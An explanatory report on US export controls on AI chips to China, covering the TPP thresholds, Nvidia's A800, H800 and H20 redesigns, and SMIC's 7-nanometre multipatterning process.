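# US chip export controls, China's chipmaking, and how hard it is to deny a country frontier computing power

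## What frontier computing power is made of and where its supply can be cut

Leading AI companies train and run their models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors at a time. Since 2018 the United States has used export controls (legal limits on what firms may sell abroad) to restrict how many of these processors China can buy and how good its own can be. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), says the controls are meant to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI while slowing China's progress, including in defence and intelligence.

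The American campaign is by far the largest attempt to keep a large industrial country from frontier compute, the computing power that the most capable AI models of the day require. It is therefore the main evidence on whether this can be done. China has its own chip industry and plenty of money. Its national chip fund alone has put more than 686 billion yuan (about €87.5 billion) into the industry since 2014, according to *Semiconductors* by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. But when the controls began, the United States and a handful of friendly countries held nearly every difficult step of production. Denial will seldom start from a better position, so a failure here would be strong evidence against trying it elsewhere, stronger than a success would be in favor of it.

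### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, multiplies and adds numbers in parallel, hundreds of trillions of times a second. It does this arithmetic on a logic die, which is a single piece of processed silicon. Buyers receive a package containing one or more logic dies with memory beside them.

How much a logic die can do depends first on how many transistors fit on it, which in turn depends on the process node. A node is a generation of chipmaking, named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the density of the 3-nanometre-class process for Nvidia's Rubin chips at roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reaches 113 million.

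A designer who can't pack transistors more densely can use more silicon instead, up to a point. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, and large dies fail more often. Defects land roughly at random on a wafer, the silicon disc that a factory cuts into dies. In the simplest model, the yield, or share of dies that work, is therefore e^(−DA), where D is the number of fatal defects per unit area and A is the die's area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 45 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 20 per cent of dies twice that size. Designers who want still more silicon put several dies in one package, as Nvidia does with two in its Blackwell generation.

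A logic die can't use its full arithmetic capacity if data reach it too slowly. To supply data faster, manufacturers stack memory dies on top of one another and place the stack, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon that does no computing but carries thousands of fine copper connections, which move data much faster than a circuit board's wiring can. SemiAnalysis's *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of HBM for Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second. The later B200, a Blackwell chip, has 180 gigabytes and 8 terabytes a second.

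A large model also needs a fast network, because it runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips, and all of them can send data to the others at once, at 900 gigabytes a second per chip. Between racks the rate drops to about 100 gigabytes a second per chip, so programmers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside one rack. Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips, makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips across 16 racks, and each chip can send 400 gigabytes a second. Larger systems of this kind need more switches and optical links, which use power and break down.

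### The few firms that make the parts

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and leave the manufacturing to other companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers, including Huawei, had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and two thirds of the computing capacity. Design alone is a high barrier. *How AI Chips Are Made* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes that Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people and spend a year or longer on each leading chip.

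Nearly all of these designs go to one manufacturer, TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC makes the logic dies and assembles them with the HBM, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC and the memory makers depend on suppliers of chipmaking machines, above all lithography machines, which print circuits on the wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. A factory without them can still get finer features out of DUV by printing one layer in several passes (multipatterning), but this slows production and raises its cost.

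IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists what a newcomer needs: design software, machines and materials, intellectual property, and people who know how to run a factory and develop new processes. Nobody else has joined the leading chipmakers because money can buy some of these things quickly but not experience, and the leaders keep advancing while a newcomer learns.

The scarcest part also limits how much the whole chain can produce. In late 2025 that part was probably HBM, even for Nvidia. A government that wants to deny another country compute therefore needs to control only one step, provided the other country cannot replace it.

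### How to count compute

A country's compute is the number of chips it has times the performance of each chip, so shortfalls in the two multiply. A country with a quarter as many chips as another, each with half the performance, has an eighth of the compute.

American law measures the performance of a single chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls:

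TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each step as two operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying by bit length stops a designer from changing the score by quoting a different format. If the formats still give different scores, the highest score counts.

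The 2023 rule controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers some weaker chips based on their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area.

To measure the computing power of whole countries and companies, analysts prefer a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) defines it by peak 8-bit operations per second. Its figures imply about 1,979 trillion for one H100, which gives that chip a TPP near 15,800, more than three times the legal threshold. According to the paper, two data-centre campuses for the AI company Anthropic hold 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Each counts as about two thirds of an H100, so together they come to about 870,000 H100e.

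Most such totals rest on estimates, because companies rarely publish unit sales. You et al. used revenue and likely prices to estimate that 2.54 million Blackwell chips were sold outside China up to October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive put the number at 3 million, so the estimate is about 15 per cent lower. An error of that size is tolerable when the gap being measured is tenfold, but less tolerable when the gap is small.

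A more serious weakness is that H100e measures only arithmetic. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, and so the same score, but it has more memory bandwidth, at 4.8 terabytes a second. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's stored parameters again for every token, or fragment of a word. If these parameters fill 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user at a time, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to about 48 tokens a second and the H200 to about 69. TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, had fewer processing cores than the H100 but kept fast memory, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as optimised for inference, the running of finished models.

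Networks and software also matter. Epoch AI reports that the choice of serving software can change a model's speed more than tenfold on identical hardware. Nvidia's software is far more mature than Huawei's, so H100e probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips in that respect, though Huawei's output looks better when measured by memory bandwidth than by H100e. H100e can also mislead about growth. Epoch AI's data collection *AI chips* includes a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Even so, most of the evidence exists only in H100e. The unit is good for comparing orders of magnitude but poor for predicting whether one system will beat another at a given job.

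### What would count as denial

A figure for computing power can describe a stock, which is all the compute installed at a date, or a flow, which is what a country makes or acquires in a year. The difference matters because export controls act on the flow and cannot remove chips that are already installed. Those chips stay useful for some time. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

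But the computing capacity sold worldwide each year has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, about 60 per cent of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old. If a country's supply stopped completely, its share of the world's stock would fall by more than half within twelve months, even if it kept every chip it had. A stockpile would therefore delay the effects of a cutoff, but not for long.

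Denial can be relative, keeping a country behind the leader, or absolute, keeping it below a fixed amount of compute whatever the leader has. American policy towards China has mostly aimed at relative denial, which is best measured by each country's share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 10 per cent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in China, against 72 per cent in the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced absolute ceilings by setting cumulative limits on the computing power that most countries could import, though China faced a near-total refusal rather than a ceiling. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

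The same rule put controls on the parameters of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that rate, 30,000 H100s would pass 10^26 operations in a little over three months. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the chips shipped by late 2025, so keeping a country under a ceiling that low would require almost perfect enforcement. Relative denial can work despite many leaks, but only while the leader adds computing power faster than the other side can smuggle, rent and manufacture it.

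### Where the cut can fall

A government can block finished chips, chip components, chipmaking machines, or rented access to chips in another country.

Blocking finished chips works fastest, but it is also the easiest control to evade. An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, and thousands of them can pass through dealers and server makers. Sending legally bought chips on to a buyer who is not allowed to have them is called diversion. Controls on components affect a country that designs its own chips but cannot make every part. The United States added HBM and more of the tools for making it to its controls in December 2024, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

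Chipmaking machines are easier to track than chips. An EUV machine can weigh 165 tons, and only one company sells them. But withholding these machines does not reduce this year's chip imports, and machines delivered earlier keep working. The effect grows over years, as factories in other countries move to nodes that the target country cannot reach.

Rented access was the last of the four to come under firm control. A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia, for example, over the internet without importing anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced restrictions on such arrangements in November 2026, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that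 supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

The legal controls work in much the same way in each case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, and an exporter who wants to send one to a restricted destination must apply for a licence. For AI chips, BIS requires the application to state the goods' combined total processing performance (TPP) and include a purchase order. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China, which the government later relaxed for particular Nvidia chips. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. It covers only the organisations and subsidiaries it names, so an unlisted firm can buy goods that its listed partner cannot.

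Neither instrument would achieve much if it covered only goods made in the United States, because the most important factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The foreign direct product rule therefore claims US control over goods made abroad with American technology or tools. In 2020 BIS applied it to any firm, anywhere, that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. In December 2024 it widened the rule for both chips and chipmaking machines, but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopt matching controls. Sellers' liability depends on what they knew about the final use of the goods, which gives careless exporters some protection and encourages dishonest middlemen to keep their paperwork in order.

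## 2018 to 2023: the first bans and the chips redesigned to pass them

The American campaign began with EUV lithography machines. In 2018 SMIC ordered one from ASML. The machines were already on an export control list that the Netherlands shares with the United States and some forty other countries, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to ship one. The Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale. The licence lapsed in mid-2019, the Dutch did not renew it, and SMIC never got its machine. Washington needed no new rule to block the sale, because only ASML made EUV machines and a friendly government controlled their export.

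BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018, for measures it would have to take alone. Huawei was the first large target.

### Huawei, then SMIC

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The listing cut Huawei off from American goods, and from foreign goods if controlled American parts made up more than a quarter of their value. The chips that TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's designs were below that limit, so TSMC kept making them.

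BIS took a year to respond. In May 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American tools. Factories had 120 days to deliver what they had already started, and Huawei used the time to stockpile. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies until August, when BIS extended the rule to those too. From mid-September no leading chip factory outside China would openly work for Huawei without an American licence.

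BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but with much looser restrictions. It set a presumption of denial only for goods "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Few machines fit that description, because most of the equipment in a 7-nanometre production line can also make 14- or 28-nanometre chips. American suppliers went on selling that equipment to SMIC.

### From a couple of generations to the largest possible lead

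The SMIC listing reflected the thinking of the time, that the United States should stay a fixed distance ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that idea in a speech on 16 September 2022 (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He called the old policy a "sliding scale" that only required staying a couple of generations ahead. For technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

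In the speech, Sullivan also cited that year's sanctions on Russia as evidence that export controls can do more than prevent particular transfers. He argued that they can wear down an adversary's capabilities if they are broad and lasting enough.

In practice, dropping the sliding scale meant that the limit on chips no longer had to rise as American chips improved. If the limit stays fixed, the gap between American chips and the best ones China may buy widens without any new rules. Three weeks after the speech, BIS set the limit at about the level of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, has seven and a half times the arithmetic performance that the limit allowed.

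The Bureau of Industry and Security gave narrower grounds for the rule than Sullivan did. Its text cited nuclear weapons design, missiles, military decision-making and surveillance, and the bureau wanted to limit the damage to ordinary trade. Letting weaker chips through makes sense if the aim is to keep supercomputers out of weapons laboratories. It makes less sense if the aim is to keep the American lead large, because every additional chip then counts, and weaker chips in large numbers may provide a great deal of computing power.

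### The rule of 7 October 2022

Nvidia learned the outline of the rule early. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia the company needed a licence to sell China the A100, the forthcoming H100, or any future chip that matched the A100 in both arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips.

The October rule made this general. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of these limits:

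- its links to other chips, memory excluded, could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions;
- its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to at least 4,800.

The second limit uses the same scale as TPP, the measure that BIS adopted a year later. Exporters had to use the highest figures in the manufacturer's brochure, excluding the boost that some chips get from skipping zeros. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the second limit. Its links run at 600 gigabytes a second, which is exactly the other limit.

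Through the foreign direct product rule, the limits also applied to chips made abroad, including Chinese designs made by TSMC. One was the BR100, from the Chinese firm Biren. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list it at 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second, slightly more than the H100's 989 trillion. The restrictions on TSMC kept it off the market. BIS applied a broader version of the rule to 28 organisations already on the Entity List, many of them supercomputing centres and their suppliers. It explained that many of the supercomputer components based on American technology came from factories outside the United States, which a conventional export ban would not reach.

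The other half of the rule concerned factories. It required a licence for any American-controlled item, down to the simplest spare part, if the exporter knew that it would help develop or make chips at a factory in China producing any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those nodes;
- NAND flash memory, the kind used for storage, with 128 or more layers of cells;
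- DRAM, the working memory from which HBM is built, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines) of 18 nanometres or less.

An exporter who did not know what a factory made still needed a licence to send it chipmaking equipment, materials, software or know-how. Anyone supplying Chinese companies that were trying to build their own chipmaking machines also needed one. BIS would presume denial for nearly all applications, but it would review those for Chinese factories owned by American or allied companies case by case.

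BIS also required a licence to export eleven kinds of machine to any customer in China. All of them deposit thin films on the wafer, mostly of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. None was a lithography machine, because the best of those came from the Netherlands and Japan.

The rule covered people as well as goods. A "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident or an American company) now needed a licence to ship, help to ship or service equipment for the advanced factories, even if the equipment was wholly foreign. Existing law allowed such restrictions on work that supported weapons of mass destruction. BIS reasoned that China mixes civilian and military industry so thoroughly that an engineer cannot tell where the chips will end up. It therefore required a licence whether or not the engineer knew of a weapons use. This part of the rule took effect on 12 October, five days after publication.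 ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved quickly on purpose. When companies later complained that they had no time to prepare, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines for making advanced chips and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

The limits on factories were close to what China's best factories could already do. SMIC had been producing 14-nanometre chips since 2019. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights reported a 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine, but the chip was small and simple, and many observers doubted that SMIC could make complex processors that way in large numbers without EUV. Until August 2023, observers generally expected SMIC to stay around 14 nanometres, and perhaps slip back as its American machines went without parts and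 service.

### Waiting for Japan and the Netherlands

American toolmakers now had to refuse orders that Japanese and Dutch competitors could still accept. ASML's immersion DUV scanners were the most important foreign machines for a factory without EUV. They project light through a film of water to print the finest lines possible with DUV, and SMIC could not make chips below 14 nanometres without them.

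The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in late January 2023. Japan announced controls on 23 kinds of equipment in March, and they took effect on 23 July, nine and a half months after the American rule. The Dutch controls, which covered ASML's more advanced immersion scanners, took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American rule. ASML could still ship some machines until the end of the year under licences it already held.

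Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy equipment, much as BIS had feared they would if given a six-month delay. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. These figures overstate the rush for advanced equipment, because many of the machines were older models for ordinary chips and ASML was also working through a backlog of Chinese orders. But any advanced scanner that arrived in those months could keep working for years.

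In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to sales of some older ASML scanners to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch had not restricted these sales, but BIS could because the machines contained some American parts.

### The A800 and H800

Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. To keep selling there, it announced the A800 in early November 2022, a month after the rule and about ten weeks after the August letter. The A800 was an A100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It computed as fast as the A100, but it needed no licence because the rule covered only chips that reached both the computing limit and the link-speed limit.

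CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains how Nvidia managed this so quickly. Chip designers include spare parts and electrical fuses so that a factory can switch off a defective section and still sell the chip. Nvidia blew the fuses that governed link speed on finished A100s. The officials who wrote the rule did not know that Nvidia could do this. They had assumed that a chip designed to exceed one limit but not the other would take the usual several years to develop, and that until then Chinese customers would have to use the V100, a 2017 chip with 40 per cent of the A100's arithmetic speed.

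The H800, a redesigned H100, followed in 2023. It kept the H100's full computing speed, which scored 15,824 on the rule's scale (989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits), but its links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

How much the H800's slower links slowed a job depended on the work, and a job that fits on one chip was unaffected. In a large training run, each exchange of results within a server takes up to 2.25 times as long on H800s as on H100s. If a run on H100s spends a tenth of its time waiting for these exchanges, the same run on H800s takes up to 12.5 per cent longer. Programmers can reduce that delay by having the chips compute while data are in transit, as DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, did when it trained on H800s. A badly organised run would lose more, but no plausible loss comes close to the lag of about two chip generations that officials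 had intended for Chinese buyers.

Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. In the year to the end of that month, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of goods to Chinese customers. That sum includes chips for gaming and other uses, so it is a rough upper limit on what China spent on the A800 and H800. According to CSIS, the news site The Information found almost no demand for large-scale smuggling during this period because the legal chips were good enough.

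### The 2023 rule and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced the fix on 17 October 2023. BIS stopped testing link speed and kept the arithmetic limit of 4,800, so the restrictions now covered the A800 and the H800. Gaming cards do a lot of arithmetic but have slow links, so the old test had spared them too. BIS replaced that protection with an exemption for consumer chips. Most of the rule took effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to stop its shipments immediately.

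If BIS had limited only TPP, a designer could have divided one forbidden chip into several small ones and sold them together. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the changes were meant to counter this tactic. BIS therefore added a test of performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of logic die. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. The A100's density is 4,992 / 826 = 6.04, so BIS had again set the limit just below that chip.

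Exporters of a band of weaker chips must notify BIS, which then has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. The band covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

These numbers determine the strongest chip that Nvidia could sell to China without even a notification. A single-die chip has to stay below a TPP of 2,400, because even on the largest practical die, about 850 square millimetres, a TPP of 2,400 means a density of 2.8, well above the 1.6 threshold. Its density must also stay below 3.2, which at a TPP close to 2,400 requires a die of about 750 square millimetres. The best permitted design is therefore a very large die that does little arithmetic for its size.

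Nvidia's H20 is almost exactly this chip. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its density is 2.9. McGuire calls it a degraded H200 and says the H200 has more than six times its processing power.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Performance density | Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
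|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | 2.9 | No | No |

Neither test in the 2023 rule counted memory, and link speed no longer mattered. So Nvidia gave the H20 the full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second, which it had cut on the H800, and 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100 has. For training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, it takes about seven H20s to replace one H100. But when running a 70-gigabyte model for a single user, memory bandwidth limits the H20 to about 57 tokens a second and the H100 to about 48. The H20's advantage shrinks and then reverses as each chip serves more users at once, because arithmetic becomes the limit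 again.

### What China bought legally

Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million chips to China in 2024. They describe most of these as H800s and H20s, but H800 exports had stopped in autumn 2023, so the great majority must have been H20s. If all of them were, they had the combined computing power of about 150,000 H100s. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Each performs 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so together they had about half the computing power of the Nvidia chips.

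Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or around 220,000 H100 equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States stopped its sale. Each H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so this implies nearly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each.

The 2023 rule roughly halved the arithmetic capacity Chinese buyers could get for their money, but left them with more memory bandwidth. Without controls, the same $18 billion would have bought some 530,000 H100s at an assumed $34,000 each, or about 410,000 at the $44,000 that Blablová and Rahman give as the original retail price. The 1.5 million H20s have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.75 million H100s, over three times what the money would otherwise have bought. This was a bad bargain for a country that mainly wanted to train frontier models, but a much better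 one for running finished models for many people. BIS had aimed the rule at training just as running models was becoming a larger part of the work.

CSIS points out that Nvidia could not meet demand in these years, so each chip sold to China also meant one fewer for another customer, usually an American one. The H20 makes this shortage worse because it takes as large a die as an H100 and more HBM. If those parts limited production, Nvidia gave up several H100s for every H100e of arithmetic that China received. The argument is weaker for any H20s made from dies too defective to sell as H100s, and Nvidia does not publish how many there were.

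The delays between 2019 and 2025 can be set side by side.

| What remained possible | Opened | Closed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign factories making Huawei's own designs | May 2019 | May 2020; deliveries ended in September | 12 to 16 months |
| Huawei buying chips designed by others | May 2020 | August 2020 | 3 months |
| Japanese tools for advanced Chinese factories | October 2022 | July 2023 | 9½ months |
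| Dutch immersion scanners for the same factories | October 2022 | September 2023; some deliveries until December | 11 to 15 months |
| Full arithmetic with slower links (A800, H800) | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 months |
| Fast memory with less arithmetic (H20) | October 2023 | April 2025 | 18 months |

BIS acted fastest in August 2020, when it only had to widen one of its own rules against a single company. It took longest to restrict the H20, even though no ally had to agree and the chip's specifications were public. Officials had to decide whether they objected to the chip at all, and they could not settle that with a limit based on arithmetic speed.

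The October 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying controlled chips through their foreign subsidiaries, but not from renting them. Although BIS asked for public comments on the risks of cloud services that same month, Epoch AI still described such renting as generally permitted in April 2026.

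## August 2023: Huawei's 7-nanometre chip and how SMIC made it

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, when Nvidia could still sell the H800 to China. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, whose department includes BIS, was visiting China that day. Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calls but published nothing about its processor, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). Buyers posted speed tests and took their phones apart on social media. The South African news site TechCentral reported that Chinese state media had declared the phone a victory in the technology war with the United States.

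TechInsights opened one of the phones within days and found a 107-square-millimetre processor, the Kirin 9000S. Its analysts measured the spacing of the transistor gates, the finest wires, and the fins, the upright strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current. The features were smaller than in SMIC's 14-nanometre process but larger than in other firms' 5-nanometre chips. The analysts concluded that SMIC had made the chip on a 7-nanometre process known as N+2.

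SMIC's earlier 7-nanometre chip, made for bitcoin mining, repeats a small circuit many times, whereas a phone processor combines many different circuits, and Huawei needed millions of those processors. TSMC had introduced its own 7-nanometre process in 2018, so MERICS puts SMIC roughly five years behind. Huawei's new chip was also a step back for the company, because TSMC had made its predecessor, the Kirin 9000 of 2020, at 5 nanometres on almost the same area of silicon.

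Two weeks after the launch, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) judged in the SemiAnalysis report *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that "the export controls are failing". Part of their evidence was a small Arm-designed processor core that Huawei and Qualcomm had both used. Samsung had made Qualcomm's version on a nominally newer process than SMIC's, yet the two cores were about equal in speed and power use. Because the design was the same, the comparison mostly tested the factories, although Samsung's process was a weak benchmark. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make A100-class AI chips in significant volumes within two years, and a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026.

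### Printing lines finer than the light allows

The names of process nodes no longer match any length on the chip. In TSMC's 7-nanometre process the finest wires repeat about every 40 nanometres and the fins about every 30. Engineers call this distance the pitch. The finest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the mask, the illumination and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. For repeating lines it cannot fall below 0.25.

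Immersion DUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the film of water under the lens allows an NA of 1.35. Their half-pitch limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 36 nanometres. ASML's NXT:1980i, the most common immersion scanner in China, has a resolution of 38 nanometres, which means a pitch of 76. An EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 can print a half-pitch of 13 nanometres, or a pitch of 26. A single EUV exposure can therefore print the wires and fins of a 7-nanometre chip, which are too fine for a single immersion exposure.

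The simplest remedy is to divide the pattern between two masks. The scanner prints every second line, the factory etches those lines into the wafer, and the scanner then prints the lines in between. Two masks with a pitch of 80 nanometres thus produce a pattern with a pitch of 40. The method's weakness is that the second exposure has to land exactly between the lines of the first.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids that problem by using a single exposure to place all the lines:

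1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 80 nanometres, and the factory etches them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition machine coats the lines, including their sides, with a thin film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from all flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the lines.
4. A second etch removes the original lines. Each has left two thin walls standing, so there are now twice as many lines, at a pitch of 40 nanometres.
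5. A final etch copies the walls into the material below.

If the factory then coats the walls and repeats the steps, it gets four lines for each one the scanner printed. This technique, called quadruple patterning, turns a printed pitch of 120 nanometres into fins 30 nanometres apart. The walls form closed loops around the original lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into separate pieces.

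Resolution did not limit SMIC to 7 nanometres either. The finest wires in TSMC's 5-nanometre process have a pitch of 28 nanometres. With quadruple patterning, the scanner has to print a pitch of only 112 nanometres, which gives a comfortable k₁ of 56 × 1.35 / 193 = 0.39. SemiAnalysis concluded in January 2023 that only a ban on immersion scanners could keep China from reaching 5 nanometres.

### What the extra steps cost

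Every extra exposure takes up scanner time. Patel and colleagues put N+2 at more than 60 lithography steps, about 40 of them critical. They assumed 60 steps on the best scanners, at 165 wafers an hour, half of what ASML advertises. One scanner running without pause then supports

165 × 720 hours / 60 steps = 1,980 finished wafers a month.

SMIC would reportedly have 15 such scanners in its first 7-nanometre factory by mid-2024, enough for about 30,000 wafers a month. If maintenance took up a fifth of the scanners' time, the figure would be closer to 24,000.

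Alignment also gets harder. Two NXT:1980i scanners can place patterns on top of each other to within 2.5 nanometres. Suppose a factory uses two masks to print 20-nanometre wires with 20-nanometre gaps, and each mask's pattern is typically off from a common reference mark by 2.5 nanometres. If the errors are independent, the typical error between the two patterns is √2 × 2.5 = 3.5 nanometres, more than a sixth of the gap. Self-aligned patterning removes this error for the lines but not for the cuts, and any unevenness in the film changes the spacing.

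Each additional step can also ruin a die. If each step ruined one die in 200, twenty extra steps would ruin nearly a tenth of them.

The process is still affordable. Patel and colleagues estimate that doing without EUV raises the cost of lithography at 5 nanometres by 55 to 60 per cent. Lithography is about 30 per cent of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total processing cost rises by less than a fifth. This excludes any loss of yield, which depends heavily on the size of the chip.

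### Why a phone chip proves less than an AI chip would

Patel and colleagues rejected a claim by some commentators in 2023 that the yield of the Kirin 9000S was 10 per cent. Their sources in China put the defect density at about 0.14 per square centimetre, twice that of comparable TSMC processes. They also saw little variation between phones, which suggested that SMIC did not have to accept chips that barely met its standards. They acknowledged that this evidence was not conclusive.

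The simple yield model, Y = e^(−DA), gives the yields such figures would imply for larger dies. The 400-square-millimetre die in the table is about the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026. The 665-square-millimetre die matches those in the Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025.

| Fatal defects per cm² (D) | Phone die, 107 mm² | AI die, 400 mm² | AI die, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
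| 0.07 | 93% | 76% | 63% |
| 0.14 | 86% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.26 | 76% | 35% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 14% | 4% |

The third row uses the defect density implied by an Epoch AI illustration, which assumes a 70 per cent yield for a later Kirin with a 137-square-millimetre die. At that density, a wafer gives roughly 450 good phone chips, about 50 good dies of 400 square millimetres, or 14 of 665. An Ascend 950 needs two of the 400-square-millimetre dies and a 910C needs two of the larger ones, so a wafer supplies 25 950s or seven 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. If the yield of the Kirin 9000S had really been 10 per cent, only about one 400-square-millimetre die in 5,500 would have worked.

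The model underestimates the yield of AI chips, because a factory can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip. But no one could tell from the phone whether SMIC could make AI chips in quantity. Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could yield more than 10 million working dies the size of an H100's each year if half the dies worked. That would require a defect density of about 0.085, well below the 0.14 they had heard. At 0.14, about a third of the dies would work, and at 0.26, about an eighth.

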